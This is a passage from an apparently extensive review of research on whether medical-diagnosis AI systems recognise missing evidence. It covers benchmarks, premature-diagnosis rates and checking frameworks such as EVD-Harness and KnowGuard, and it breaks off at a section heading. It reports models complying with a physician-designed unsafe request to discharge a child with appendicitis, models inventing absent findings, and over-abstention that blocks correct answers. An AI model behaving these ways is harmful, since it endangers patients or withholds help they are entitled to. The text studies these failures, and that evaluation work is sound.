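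The researchers also used 861 health conversations from HealthBench and 191 adversarial requests that physicians had designed to draw out unsafe answers. For both sets, they counted replies that gave advice when the model should instead have asked for details, expressed uncertainty, urged the patient to get care or refused.

They ran everything with an ordinary prompt and again with a safety prompt. In the safety prompt for the exam questions, they told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident. For the others, they asked it to say when it lacked information and to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent. The table gives failure rates with the ordinary prompt, then with the safety prompt.

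| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Adversarial requests | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

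The safety prompt helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the altered exam questions but also lost accuracy on the intact ones, where the other four models lost only about one point on average. When told to abstain unless highly confident, the models still chose a wrong option on almost half of the altered questions.

These exam results are limited evidence of how models handle missing evidence, because the altered questions still contain the full description of the patient and the task is to notice that every option is wrong. The adversarial requests have a similar limitation. In one, a five-year-old has clear signs of appendicitis and the user asks for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts. They had enough evidence to recognize the danger but complied with the unsafe request anyway.

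HealthBench includes 181 questions that lack necessary context but contain no danger signs. With the ordinary prompt, the models answered 73% to 96% of these without asking for more information. On 180 questions that lacked context but might be urgent, the failure rate was 5% to 36%. The models seem to respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

How serious the 73% to 96% figures are depends on what the replies said. When one patient asked about unexplained hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure, though some doctors would call it reasonable general information. GPT-5.4 also judged all the open-ended replies, including its own, and the second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

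### Revealing a case one finding at a time

MedEVM, the benchmark Feng and colleagues published in September 2026, tests sufficiency more directly. It contains 1,050 cases from published case reports, with about 26 findings per case. The model sees ten possible diagnoses from the start and then receives the findings one by one. After each finding, it must either wait for the next or give a diagnosis, which ends the case. It is instructed to answer as soon as the evidence rules out the other nine candidates. If it has not given a diagnosis after the last finding, it fails the case.

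The sufficiency boundary is the earliest finding at which the evidence singles out the correct diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6-sol each located it independently. The researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same finding and a fourth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirmed it three times. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurately annotated. On average, the boundary came at finding 21.

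Feng and colleagues call a diagnosis premature if it comes before the boundary, even if it is correct, and delayed if it comes after. They tested nine models and repeated the test on seven with reasoning mode on, in which the model writes out its thinking before it acts. The table shows the timing of the models' answers as shares of all cases.

| Model | Premature | At the boundary | Delayed | Never answered | Premature with reasoning |
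|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 17.6% | 2.7% | 1% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 37.0% | 9.6% | 18% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 5% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 42.7% | 6.4% | 10% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 9% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8% | 43.7% | 6.8% | 34% | Not tested |
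| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 31% | Not tested |

Without reasoning, the models with the fewest early answers also tended to be the ones that never answered, so some of their restraint was over-abstention. With reasoning, nearly every answer came too early, and accuracy fell in six of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Even when answers up to two findings early were allowed, 85.5% to 98.4% still came too soon.

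It isn't clear why reasoning made results so much worse. In *When to Stop Asking*, reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.5's errors, but that model had explicit scoring rules and only had to say which of two cases was determinable. Designers therefore need to test whether reasoning mode helps or hurts on their actual task.

The rates also depend on the set-up. The same paper reports separate baseline runs for EVD-Harness, its own checking system. In those runs, Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 49.6% of cases instead of 17.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem in those runs, giving no answer in 59.8% of cases.

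Feng and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to the ten diagnoses. With reasoning on, the gap between the top two averaged more than 99 percentage points in the six Qwen models, yet only 11% to 38% of the diagnoses they submitted were correct. Part of this gap is probably an artefact of measuring the probabilities after the model had written out its reasoning, which may already have reached an answer.

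Confidence was still somewhat useful. With reasoning off, a statistical model that used the amount of evidence and the confidence measures detected wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the language model. Without the confidence measures, the range was about 0.63 to 0.72. These predictions could help a system choose which cases to recheck, but they are too weak to be the only basis for deciding when to stop.

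### The order of findings and misleading findings

If confidence tracked the evidence well, the order of the findings should matter little once the model has seen them all. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings before the boundary, and the final outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons. Much of that is expected, because a model that answers early has seen different findings in each ordering.

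Even among runs that reached the boundary in both orders, with identical evidence and nearly identical probabilities, 3.6% to 20.6% ended differently. Some of this may be general instability, since merely reassigning the letters A to J among the diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes.

In each of 318 cases, the researchers added a finding that supported a wrong diagnosis, and they wrote a weak and a strong version of it. One patient had an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the bowel, and an X-ray showed dye flowing through it into the bowel. The added finding was an inflamed cervix, which suggested chronic cervicitis but did not explain why dye entered the bowel.

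When the misleading finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points more than the weak one. Even when the finding came after the boundary, the strong version made models 3.9 to 17.9 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. Collecting more evidence when there is already enough can therefore make a diagnosis worse.

### Holding back early answers

To measure the harm from early answers, Feng and colleagues ran an experiment called Natural Gate, with the models' reasoning turned off. They restarted every case that a model had answered early. Whenever the model tried to answer before the boundary, the software discarded the answer and showed the next finding. From the boundary on, the model could answer or keep waiting as usual.

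Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-8B went from 10.4% to 55.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 47.1% to 82.8%. Only 1.9% to 6.2% of the cases went from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one or none. Across the whole benchmark, the gain depended on how often a model had answered early, and was 44.9 points for Qwen3-8B but only 5.3 for each Kimi model.

This is good evidence that the models could have used the findings they didn't wait for. It is much weaker evidence that a real system could achieve the same gains, because the software used an answer key to decide when to let the model answer. Part of the gain also follows from how the boundary is defined, as the point where the correct diagnosis becomes identifiable.

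A useful comparison would block all answers until the last finding. This requires no answer key, and the last finding comes only about four findings after the boundary on average. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 1,035 other cases and 11 models. When the models saw the question first, they gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were 76.5% correct. When the researchers held back the question until all the evidence had arrived, it scored 95.0%, almost the same as when it saw the whole case at once. Much of the gain may therefore come simply from waiting for the full record.

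The boundaries are probably reasonable for these cases, but the cases are unusually clear-cut. Only 1,810 of the 7,472 questions that entered the annotation and final quality checks passed, and requiring three models to agree exactly favours cases with an obvious turning point. The three models could also make the same mistakes, and people checked only 200 cases.

GPT-5.4 chose the nine alternatives on the closed list of diagnoses, and a different nine could also move the boundary. Doctors diagnosing real patients don't have a list that is certain to include the right answer.

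The strictness of unique identification doesn't excuse most of the early answers here, because only 10% to 47% of them were correct.

The biggest difference from a clinic is that the models in MedEVM could delay a diagnosis but could not request specific findings. The next finding always arrives, even if the model has not identified what is missing, whereas a real patient's biopsy result arrives only if someone orders the biopsy.

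## Checks that do not rely on the model's confidence

Some developers have replaced the model's confidence with a fixed rule, medical knowledge from outside the model, or quotations from the patient's record. All of these systems still use a language model for some judgements, and many of their failures begin with those judgements.

### A fixed checklist: OLDCARTS

Clinicians use the mnemonic OLDCARTS to question a patient about a symptom. It has eight items:

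- Onset: when the symptom began
- Location: where it is
- Duration: how long it lasts
- Character: what it feels like
- Aggravating and alleviating factors: what makes it worse or better
- Radiation: whether it spreads
- Timing: when it comes and goes
- Severity: how bad it is

Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, built a triage system designed not to diagnose until it has covered all eight items. A language model plays the triage nurse, asking one question at a time and tagging each with the item it covers. Ordinary code uses the tags to tick off the items. If the model signals that it is ready for a diagnosis before all eight are ticked, the code blocks the diagnosis and sends back a list of the missing items.

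The code has two weaknesses. It ticks an item when the nurse model generates the question, before the patient has replied, so "I don't remember" counts as much as an exact date. After 15 turns, the diagnosis also goes ahead even if the list is incomplete. Eight questions fit into 15 turns, but the average case ended with fewer than seven items ticked. The nurse model must have wasted turns on repeated or untagged questions, or on early attempts to hand over.

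The researchers tested the system on 150 cases from MedQA, with language models playing the patients and Llama 3.1 70B making the diagnoses.

| Set-up | Average items ticked | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist, one diagnostic run | 2.4 of 8 | 38.0% |
| Checklist, one diagnostic run | 6.4 of 8 | 32.7% |
| Checklist, five diagnostic runs | 6.7 of 8 | 49.3% |

Srivastava and colleagues report that the system improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, the difference between the first and last rows. But they counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the pooled answers, and five runs offer more chances than one. They did not test five runs without the checklist. The only fair test of the checklist compares the first row with the second, which has eight fewer correct cases out of 150. That drop could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the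 checklist improved diagnosis.

The system also flags a case when the diagnoses from its five runs score above 0.5 for disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.93, so it must have flagged at least 85% of cases, which is too many to be useful.

Even a completed checklist can omit the finding that matters. A nurse could ask the breathless woman all eight OLDCARTS questions without learning about recent surgery or an earlier clot, and without looking at her legs. Those are the three unknowns in her Wells score. The checklist would also require the nurse to ask whether the breathlessness spreads anywhere, a question that hardly applies to this symptom.

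Other systems ask about more than the symptom. *DocCHA* (2025) has a separate module for history such as medication, exposures, chronic illness and family history. *DiagLink* (2026) first completes a fixed template, then asks questions aimed at the diagnoses on its list. That order seems sensible because the template catches routine omissions and the later questions can cover details specific to the suspected disease.

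A checklist is also less reliable when the diagnosing model fills it in. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, has the model list the evidence for its diagnosis. Software compares the listed symptoms with evidence extracted separately from the patient's side. For other requirements, such as how long the symptoms have lasted, the software uses the values the model reported, so a model that invented a duration could pass.

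### Guideline criteria: Mapis

A guideline for a particular disease can list the findings that matter. For example, to diagnose polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder, doctors look for at least two of three features: irregular periods, an excess of male hormones, and polycystic ovaries on ultrasound. They must also rule out other causes.

*Mapis* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns these criteria into a sequence of steps. A language model first sorts the patient's record into standard fields.

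1. An endocrinology agent judges whether the periods are irregular and whether there are visible signs of excess male hormones, such as extra body hair. If both are present, the patient already has two features and goes straight to step 4.
2. Otherwise, the agent checks the hormone blood tests.
3. If the patient has only one of these two features, a radiology agent assesses the ultrasound findings. If she has neither, the system stops, because the ultrasound could bring her total only to one.
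4. If she has two features, an exclusion agent looks for other explanations, including thyroid disease, raised prolactin and an inherited adrenal disorder.

The output is a report with a verdict and a reason for each criterion. The early stop in step 3 applies determinability.

He et al. tested Mapis on 170 patients from a hospital in Shenzhen, of whom 100 had PCOS and 70 had abnormal bleeding from another ovulation problem. With GPT-4.1, Mapis was right in 91.8% of cases. The best single model, GPT-4o with excerpts from the guideline, was right in 85.9%, a difference of ten patients. On a public dataset from India, Mapis scored 89.9% and the best conventional classifier scored 89.0%, a difference of one patient.

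Without the exclusion step, the share of positive diagnoses that were correct fell from 93.5% to 87.0%. Mapis used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single model and took 39.8 seconds per case, compared with 9.7 for the single model.

However, the hospital dataset contained only complete records, so these results don't show what Mapis does when evidence is missing. In the published algorithm, an agent can mark a criterion as "uncertain", but no branch handles that answer. The algorithm can end only with PCOS confirmed, another cause found, or PCOS excluded. A woman with one feature and no ultrasound would apparently get "PCOS excluded", even though the right response is to order the scan.

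He and colleagues also describe a false positive in a patient with mild acne and a body-hair score of 1. Mapis counted these as definite signs of excess male hormones, although her testosterone was normal. The researchers call this a "rigidity trap", meaning that the system followed the guideline too mechanically. But their prompt sets the cut-off for body hair at 2 and describes acne alone as weak evidence. A strict reading would probably have ruled her out, so the model more likely applied the criterion too loosely.

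### Leaving the rule to code

One way to avoid that kind of error is to have the model extract the facts and let code apply the rule. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), the language model reads the patient's record and fills in the values a guideline needs, and a program then follows the guideline's decision tree. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code, which the researchers tested on examples and reviewed by hand. The program makes no calls to a language model, so the same inputs always lead to the same decision by the same path.

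*Grading the Graders* (2026) uses code to calculate the possible range of an appendicitis risk score when values are missing, as in the Wells example. In one fictional case, the range was 3 to 8, so the code did not confirm the language model's confident diagnosis. In another, a blood count was missing, but every possible score, from 7 to 9, meant high risk, so the code accepted the model's judgement.

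Code still can't correct a false input. In one case in *NSIDDx* (2026), a 64-year-old woman had sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that had caused swollen lymph nodes in her chest. When the language model put her case into a standard format, it listed seven symptoms as absent, including cough, fever and weight loss. It had inferred their absence from the story, even where the text did not deny them. The scoring program then ranked sarcoidosis last, although the language model had ranked it first.

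A guideline can also organise the work without stopping it when data are missing. *MedAgent-Pro* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws up a plan for each disease and skips the steps for which it has no data. For example, if it has only a photograph of the back of the eye, it assesses glaucoma without a visual-field test. On the researchers' glaucoma images, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the disease) was 90.4%, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o. But it decides what to skip based only on which data are available, without checking whether the missing test could change the diagnosis.

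### Medical knowledge from outside the model: KnowGuard

Many complaints have dozens of possible causes, and no single guideline covers them all. In *KnowGuard*, Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore built a knowledge graph from more than 300 World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. It contains about 22,000 medical entities, such as drugs and diseases, and more than 100,000 links between them. Each link records a fact, such as a drug's side effect, along with the source text and an image of the page.

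KnowGuard starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. After each answer from the patient, it does three things:

1. It expands its pool of facts. The software finds facts that share an entity with those already in the pool, and GPT-4 writes search queries based on the patient's latest answer.
2. It ranks the facts and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
3. GPT-4 reads the patient's information and the top facts, then either gives a diagnosis or asks another question.

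The ranking formula, with the weights that worked best, is:

priority = (0.2 × similarity + 0.6 × relevance + 0.35 × coherence) × group weight

Similarity measures how close a fact is in meaning to the patient's latest answer. Relevance is GPT-4's rating of the fact. Coherence counts how often the fact's entities have already come up. The group weight is 1.15 if the fact concerns people like the patient, such as adolescents, and 1 otherwise. The system averages each fact's new priority with its old one, so earlier findings lose influence gradually.

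In one example, KnowGuard correctly diagnoses a patient who has abdominal pain by using the graph's link between a class of HIV drugs and acute pancreatitis.

GPT-4 still makes the final decision. The graph may supply the fact that surgery raises the risk of a clot, but GPT-4 has to identify that nobody has asked the patient about surgery. In the published results, KnowGuard without any outside evidence has exactly the same accuracy and number of turns as Scale Rating, a baseline in which the model rates its own confidence. This suggests that KnowGuard still depends partly on the model's confidence, and it seems to give GPT-4 better information on which to base that rating.

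The researchers tested it on three sets of cases, using GPT-4 in every system. Each method in the table also uses written reasoning and repeated sampling.

| Method | AfriMed-QA | MedQA | CRAFT-MD | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Decision (answer now, yes or no?) | 64.6% | 72.9% | 70.0% | 13.0 |
| Scale Rating | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% | 5.7 |
| KnowGuard | 73.2% | 74.1% | 72.0% | 5.7 |

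Dang and colleagues report that KnowGuard improves accuracy by 3.93 percentage points and saves 7.27 turns. Both figures match its average advantage over Binary Decision, a method that asks many questions. Compared with Scale Rating, KnowGuard was 8.7 percentage points more accurate but saved no turns.

The gain may be smaller on new cases because the researchers appear to have chosen the weights using the same three datasets on which they report results. Raising the relevance weight from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered accuracy on AfriMed-QA from 73.2% to 68.5%, a larger change than the 3.93-point gain.

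In a version without the group weight, also removing the ranking of facts cut the average conversation from six or seven turns to about three and lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 6.4 points. The large amount of relevant-looking text may have led GPT-4 to judge that it had enough information. Watanabe and colleagues found a similar bias in newer models, although the extra text in their study was about the patient.

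*VeriDx* (2026) uses outside knowledge for something closer to a true sufficiency check. It compares the case with each candidate disease's profile, which lists the critical tests, and records which of them are missing. It removes a candidate only if there is explicit evidence against it, so an unresolved finding does not count as a negative one.

### Checking the cited findings: EVD-Harness

EVD-Harness, which Feng and colleagues tested on their MedEVM benchmark, requires the model to support its diagnosis with quotations before submitting it. In an offline preparation stage, a language model reads published case reports and extracts the final diagnosis, the competing diagnoses, the features they share and the findings that distinguished them. These extracts are checked against the source passages and compiled into a wiki with pages on diseases, tests and pairs of easily confused conditions.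 The researchers excluded the reports behind MedEVM and other benchmarks.

When a case begins, the system follows these steps after each new finding:

1. It adds the finding to a complete record of the evidence and retrieves the wiki pages relevant to the ten possible diagnoses.
2. The model proposes a diagnosis or decides to wait. It sees all the evidence but only its last two actions, so that a long run of waiting does not encourage it to keep waiting.
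3. If it proposes a diagnosis, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate conversation. This reviewer, called the witness, explains which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, names any missing information that could change the choice, and copies out the supporting passages.
4. Code checks that each passage is an exact copy from the record. If the witness has accepted the diagnosis but a quotation doesn't match, it gets one chance to correct it.
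5. The system submits the diagnosis if the witness has accepted it, found no important gap and supplied valid quotations. Otherwise, it waits for the next finding.

The table shows results for each model alone and then with EVD-Harness.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Premature answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
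| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

With EVD-Harness, the models' accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points. Reordering the findings changed the outcome in 0.9% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 28.5% to 44.5% without it.

Most of Claude Opus 4.8's 51.1-point gain came from changes other than evidence checking. On a subset of 200 cases, Opus scored 37.5% alone and 75.0% inside EVD-Harness with the wiki and the witness turned off. The harness showed Opus only its last two actions and changed how it submitted answers, which largely fixed its failure to submit any. Adding the wiki and the witness raised its score to 86.5%. The other four models scored slightly lower with them turned off than they did alone, so the wiki and the witness account for all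 of those models' improvement.

The researchers also removed the wiki and the witness separately on these 200 cases. Each cell below gives the share of correct diagnoses, then the share of premature answers.

| Model | Full system | No witness | No wiki | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5%, 15.0% | 72.0%, 19.5% | 63.0%, 47.0% | 57.5%, 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.5%, 18.0% | 65.0%, 24.0% | 54.0%, 63.0% | 43.0%, 71.0% |
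| Qwen3-32B | 63.0%, 14.5% | 58.5%, 23.0% | 50.5%, 39.5% | 46.5%, 50.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.0%, 20.5% | 74.0%, 27.0% | 66.0%, 46.5% | 60.0%, 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.5%, 15.0% | 77.5%, 18.0% | 77.5%, 9.0% | 75.0%, 28.5% |

For every model except Opus, the wiki did far more than the witness to prevent premature answers. With the witness but no wiki, models still answered prematurely in 39.5% to 63.0% of cases. This fits with o3-pro's failure to catch its own errors in ClinDet-Bench. If a model lacks the knowledge of which finding separates two diseases, repeated checks won't help it detect that the finding is missing.

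Part of the wiki's effect on timing may have little to do with its content. Giving those four models randomly chosen wiki pages lowered the rate of premature wrong answers (from 26.0% to 12.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, for example), but accuracy rose by only one point. Pages that contrasted the diagnoses on the list helped much more.

The witness can also block correct answers. On DiagnosisArena, a set of questions that provide all the information at once, every model did better without it, by 2.2 to 7.8 points. Opus scored 77.6% with the wiki alone and 69.8% with the witness added. The scoring slightly understates the witness's value, because it counts every blocked answer as wrong and gives no credit for blocking a wrong diagnosis, which would have some value in a clinic. But the results do show that models abstain too often with the witness when there is no more evidence to wait for.

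The quotation check can pass a quotation that reverses the report's meaning. If a report states "no evidence of a clot", the words "evidence of a clot" are an exact copy. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for signs of bowel cancer in clinical notes, therefore first checks that the quoted text exists and then asks a language model whether it supports the finding in context. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) similarly uses fixed rules to check whether a cited source exists, is current and belongs to the right patient, and separate checks for negation, timing and strength of wording. In EVD-Harness, only the witness judges whether a quotation supports the diagnosis.

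Feng and colleagues don't report running times or token counts, but the system probably requires considerable computation, because it calls the model at least once for every new finding and again whenever it proposes a diagnosis.

### Choosing between them

The systems differ in which diseases they cover, what a reviewer can inspect afterwards and how much they leave to a language model.

| System | Diseases covered | What a reviewer can inspect | What a model still judges |
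|---|---|---|---|
| OLDCARTS checklist | Any complaint, but only the symptom itself | Which items the system asked about | What to ask, and the diagnosis |
| Mapis | PCOS | A verdict and reason for each criterion | Whether the patient meets each criterion |
| KnowGuard | Those in the WHO guidelines | The top-ranked facts and their sources | Which facts are relevant, and when to stop |
| EVD-Harness | Those in its case reports, with a list of ten candidates | The quotations and the witness's explanation | The diagnosis, and whether the evidence supports it |

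EVD-Harness depends most on a second judgement, which comes from the same model that made the diagnosis. A second model from a different developer might share fewer of the first model's blind spots, but the researchers did not test one. The OLDCARTS code counts ticked items without a second judgement, but the count is a poor measure of whether the evidence is sufficient.

If a guideline gives clear criteria for a disease, it is probably best to have code apply them, and a reviewer then only needs to compare the extracted findings with the record. Few diseases have such clear criteria. For the rest, the EVD-Harness results support giving the model written contrasts between the likely diagnoses, and adding a witness only where the system can obtain more evidence.

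## Identifying the missing test, symptom or image

When a check finds the evidence insufficient, the system has to work out what information to collect. It can do this only if the patient's record shows which findings are missing and why.

### Why a finding is missing

A finding can be unknown for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. The table gives examples for the breathless woman who may have a clot in her lung.

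| Status of the finding | Example | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked or examined | Nobody has looked at her legs | Request the examination |
| Asked and denied | She says she has had no recent surgery | Record surgery as absent |
| Asked, but she doesn't know | She can't remember whether an old leg problem was a clot | Check old records or ask her family |
| Ordered but not back | Her blood sample is at the laboratory | Wait, or act first if waiting is dangerous |
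| Unobtainable | The hospital's scanner is broken | Decide without it, or transfer her |

A system should not treat a missing answer as a denial, because only a denial is evidence against a diagnosis. Suppose a patient has had both recent surgery and an earlier clot, but nobody has asked about either. A system that reads these unknowns as negative classifies a current clot as "unlikely" and orders a D-dimer test instead of the CT scan she should have. If the D-dimer result were falsely normal, the search for a clot could end there.

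Language models often make this error, and assumed values caused most of the wrong answers that the physician reviewed in ClinDet-Bench. Developers can warn against it in the prompt, as Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026) do in *CDEG* by instructing their diagnostic agent not to infer a positive, negative or normal finding from a pending or unavailable test. Storing each test's status in a separate field is safer, because ordinary code can then check it.

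In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) tested a structured patient summary with separate lists of symptoms the patient has and symptoms the patient denies. The summary has no field for questions the patient couldn't answer.

In one case printed in full, which uses a prose summary, a 59-year-old man with abdominal pain and jaundice said at turn 5 that he didn't know his vital signs. The system still listed them as missing after turns 6, 8, 11 and 15, though it didn't ask him again because it had instructions not to repeat questions.

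### Comparing the record with diagnostic criteria

The simplest way to find a gap is to ask a language model to list what is missing. Ge and colleagues' system, ClinicalAgents, does this after generating hypotheses, and returns the case to an earlier stage if the list contains any items. The list depends on the model's medical knowledge, so it can omit an important test or include one that would change nothing.

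Published diagnostic criteria give the model a definite standard for checking the record. Zhou and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to train a set of models called ConfiDx. They collected criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system, including the American Diabetes Association's criteria for type 1 diabetes. They then removed the diagnoses from the hospital notes of patients with these diseases.

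Language-model agents marked the passages that matched the criteria, and medical experts verified them. The researchers then masked some of these passages in half of the notes to create incomplete cases. Experts checked that the masking had not changed the diagnosis.

The researchers trained four open models, each with 70 billion parameters, on 17,057 notes covering 12 of the diseases. For each note, the model had to name the disease, explain which findings supported it, judge whether the evidence was complete, and explain any uncertainty.

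In one example, the note suggested acute liver failure. Doctors can make that diagnosis only if the patient had no earlier cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and the note did not establish this. ConfiDx identified a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis as a possible alternative. A model that treated the missing history as "no cirrhosis" would not have detected the gap.

| Test notes | Score for recognising incomplete evidence | Score for explaining the uncertainty |
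|---|---|---|
| Diseases included in training | 0.594 to 0.658 | 0.214 to 0.245 |
| Six diseases not included in training | 0.471 on average | 0.142 to 0.187 |
| A second hospital system | 0.497 on average | 0.162 on average |

Before training, the best of the four models scored 0.057 for recognising incomplete evidence, and the average score for explaining it was 0.017. Half of the notes were incomplete, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The recognition score is therefore probably the share of incomplete notes that the model flagged, rather than its accuracy on all notes.

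Training helped a great deal, but ConfiDx was much better at recognising that something was missing than at explaining what. This is a serious weakness for a system that has to go back for the evidence, because it can't choose between asking a question and ordering a scan without identifying what is missing.

Zhou and colleagues also gave five commercial models the correct diagnosis and its criteria for 20 published case reports, and asked only whether the evidence was sufficient. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.45 and 0.65, while the ConfiDx models scored between 0.80 and 0.90. With only 20 cases, that put the best commercial model three answers behind the weakest ConfiDx model. Newer versions have since replaced all five commercial models.

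Medical experts working alone did better than ConfiDx at every task on 200 notes about diseases it was not trained on. The experts then gave ConfiDx their diagnoses and looked at its output. With this help, one group improved by 10.7% at recognising incomplete evidence and by 26.3% at explaining it, although their diagnoses barely improved. ConfiDx's diagnosis differed from that group's first diagnosis in 42 cases, and the experts had been wrong in 28 of them. Such a difference might therefore be a useful reason to look for more evidence.

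Masking a finding imperfectly imitates a real gap, because the doctor who wrote the note had the finding and wrote the rest with it in mind. A doctor still waiting for a result tends to write differently, listing more possibilities and more plans for further tests.

An unmet criterion is also not always a critical gap, and the researchers had to exclude diseases without clear criteria.

### Searching similar past cases

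If there are no criteria to follow, a system can look at what doctors recorded for similar patients. ClinicalAgents searches a database of past cases using the current patient's evidence and the diagnoses under consideration. It then gives each finding that this patient lacks an importance score:

importance = (sum of the similarities of the retrieved cases that contain the finding) / (number of retrieved cases)

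Similarity measures how closely a past case matches the current one. The system flags a finding as potentially missing if its score is above a cut-off.

In an invented example, the system retrieves three cases with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the first and third include a CT scan. The scan's score is (0.9 + 0 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.53. If the cut-off is 0.4, the system flags the scan.

This score favours findings that doctors commonly record over findings that separate the candidate diagnoses. If all three cases include a blood pressure reading, blood pressure scores 0.8, even if it would be the same under every diagnosis on the list. If only the second patient had a particular antibody test, that test scores 0.8 / 3 = 0.27 and the system ignores it, even if it is the only result that would settle the diagnosis. With three cases and a cut-off of 0.4, a finding from a single case cannot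 qualify, because its score cannot exceed 0.33.

The search can also reinforce a mistake. Because it uses the current hypotheses, a wrong leading diagnosis tends to retrieve patients who had that disease and the tests their doctors ordered for it.

In Ge and colleagues' main experiments, all the past cases were text-only, while all the test cases contained images. If the text-only cases mention imaging less often, the score will underrate it.

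### Asking what would separate the candidates

MeDxAgent looks more directly for evidence that separates the possible diagnoses. One agent questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns, while others summarise the conversation, propose diagnoses and look for gaps in the evidence. The evidence-gap agent starts with general gaps, such as missing vital signs or medical history. From turn 10, it also receives the three leading diagnoses and lists evidence that would confirm or rule out each one. For the man with jaundice, it suggested a detailed scan of the bile ducts to assess one diagnosis and a blood test for a tumour marker to assess another.

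Sanghvi and colleagues tested the system on 4,421 cases with GPT-4o. A version with only a questioning agent and a diagnosing agent diagnosed 47.1% of cases correctly, and the full system 57.4%. When GPT-4o was given the whole case at once, it diagnosed 66.8% correctly.

Adding the evidence-gap agent to a version of the system without the other new agents lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 50.6%. But the agent helped in the full system, where removing it lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 55.5%.

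The researchers attribute this result to confirmation bias. Used alone, the agent did get more information from the patient, and the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 60.0% to 57.4%. But its questions tended to seek support for the leading diagnosis, so when that diagnosis was wrong, the system kept collecting detail about the wrong disease. The full system also has a panel of simulated specialists and a medical database, which suggest a wider range of diagnoses. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

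The timing results support the same conclusion. Accuracy was 34.7% when the questioning agent began using the candidate diagnoses at turn 2, 50.4% when it began at turn 5, and 52.8% when it began at turn 10. Searching for evidence that separates the candidates works only if the right diagnosis is among them, and it is often still missing after two turns.

Other models gained less from the full system. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points for Grok 4.1 and 3.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but both did worse with the full system than with the simple version on cases from published reports.

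The simulated patient also makes these results hard to apply to a clinic. It can report only what is in the case description, and it answered "I don't know" in 58.0% of turns with the full system. If the evidence-gap agent names the right test but the case description doesn't mention it, the system wastes a turn, whereas a doctor in a hospital could order the test.

The researchers tried to remove the correct diagnosis from every case description, but in the printed case, the man with jaundice named both of his correct diagnoses at turn 6. The system still ranked a related disease first at turn 15.

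### Learning from diagnoses that went wrong: CDEG

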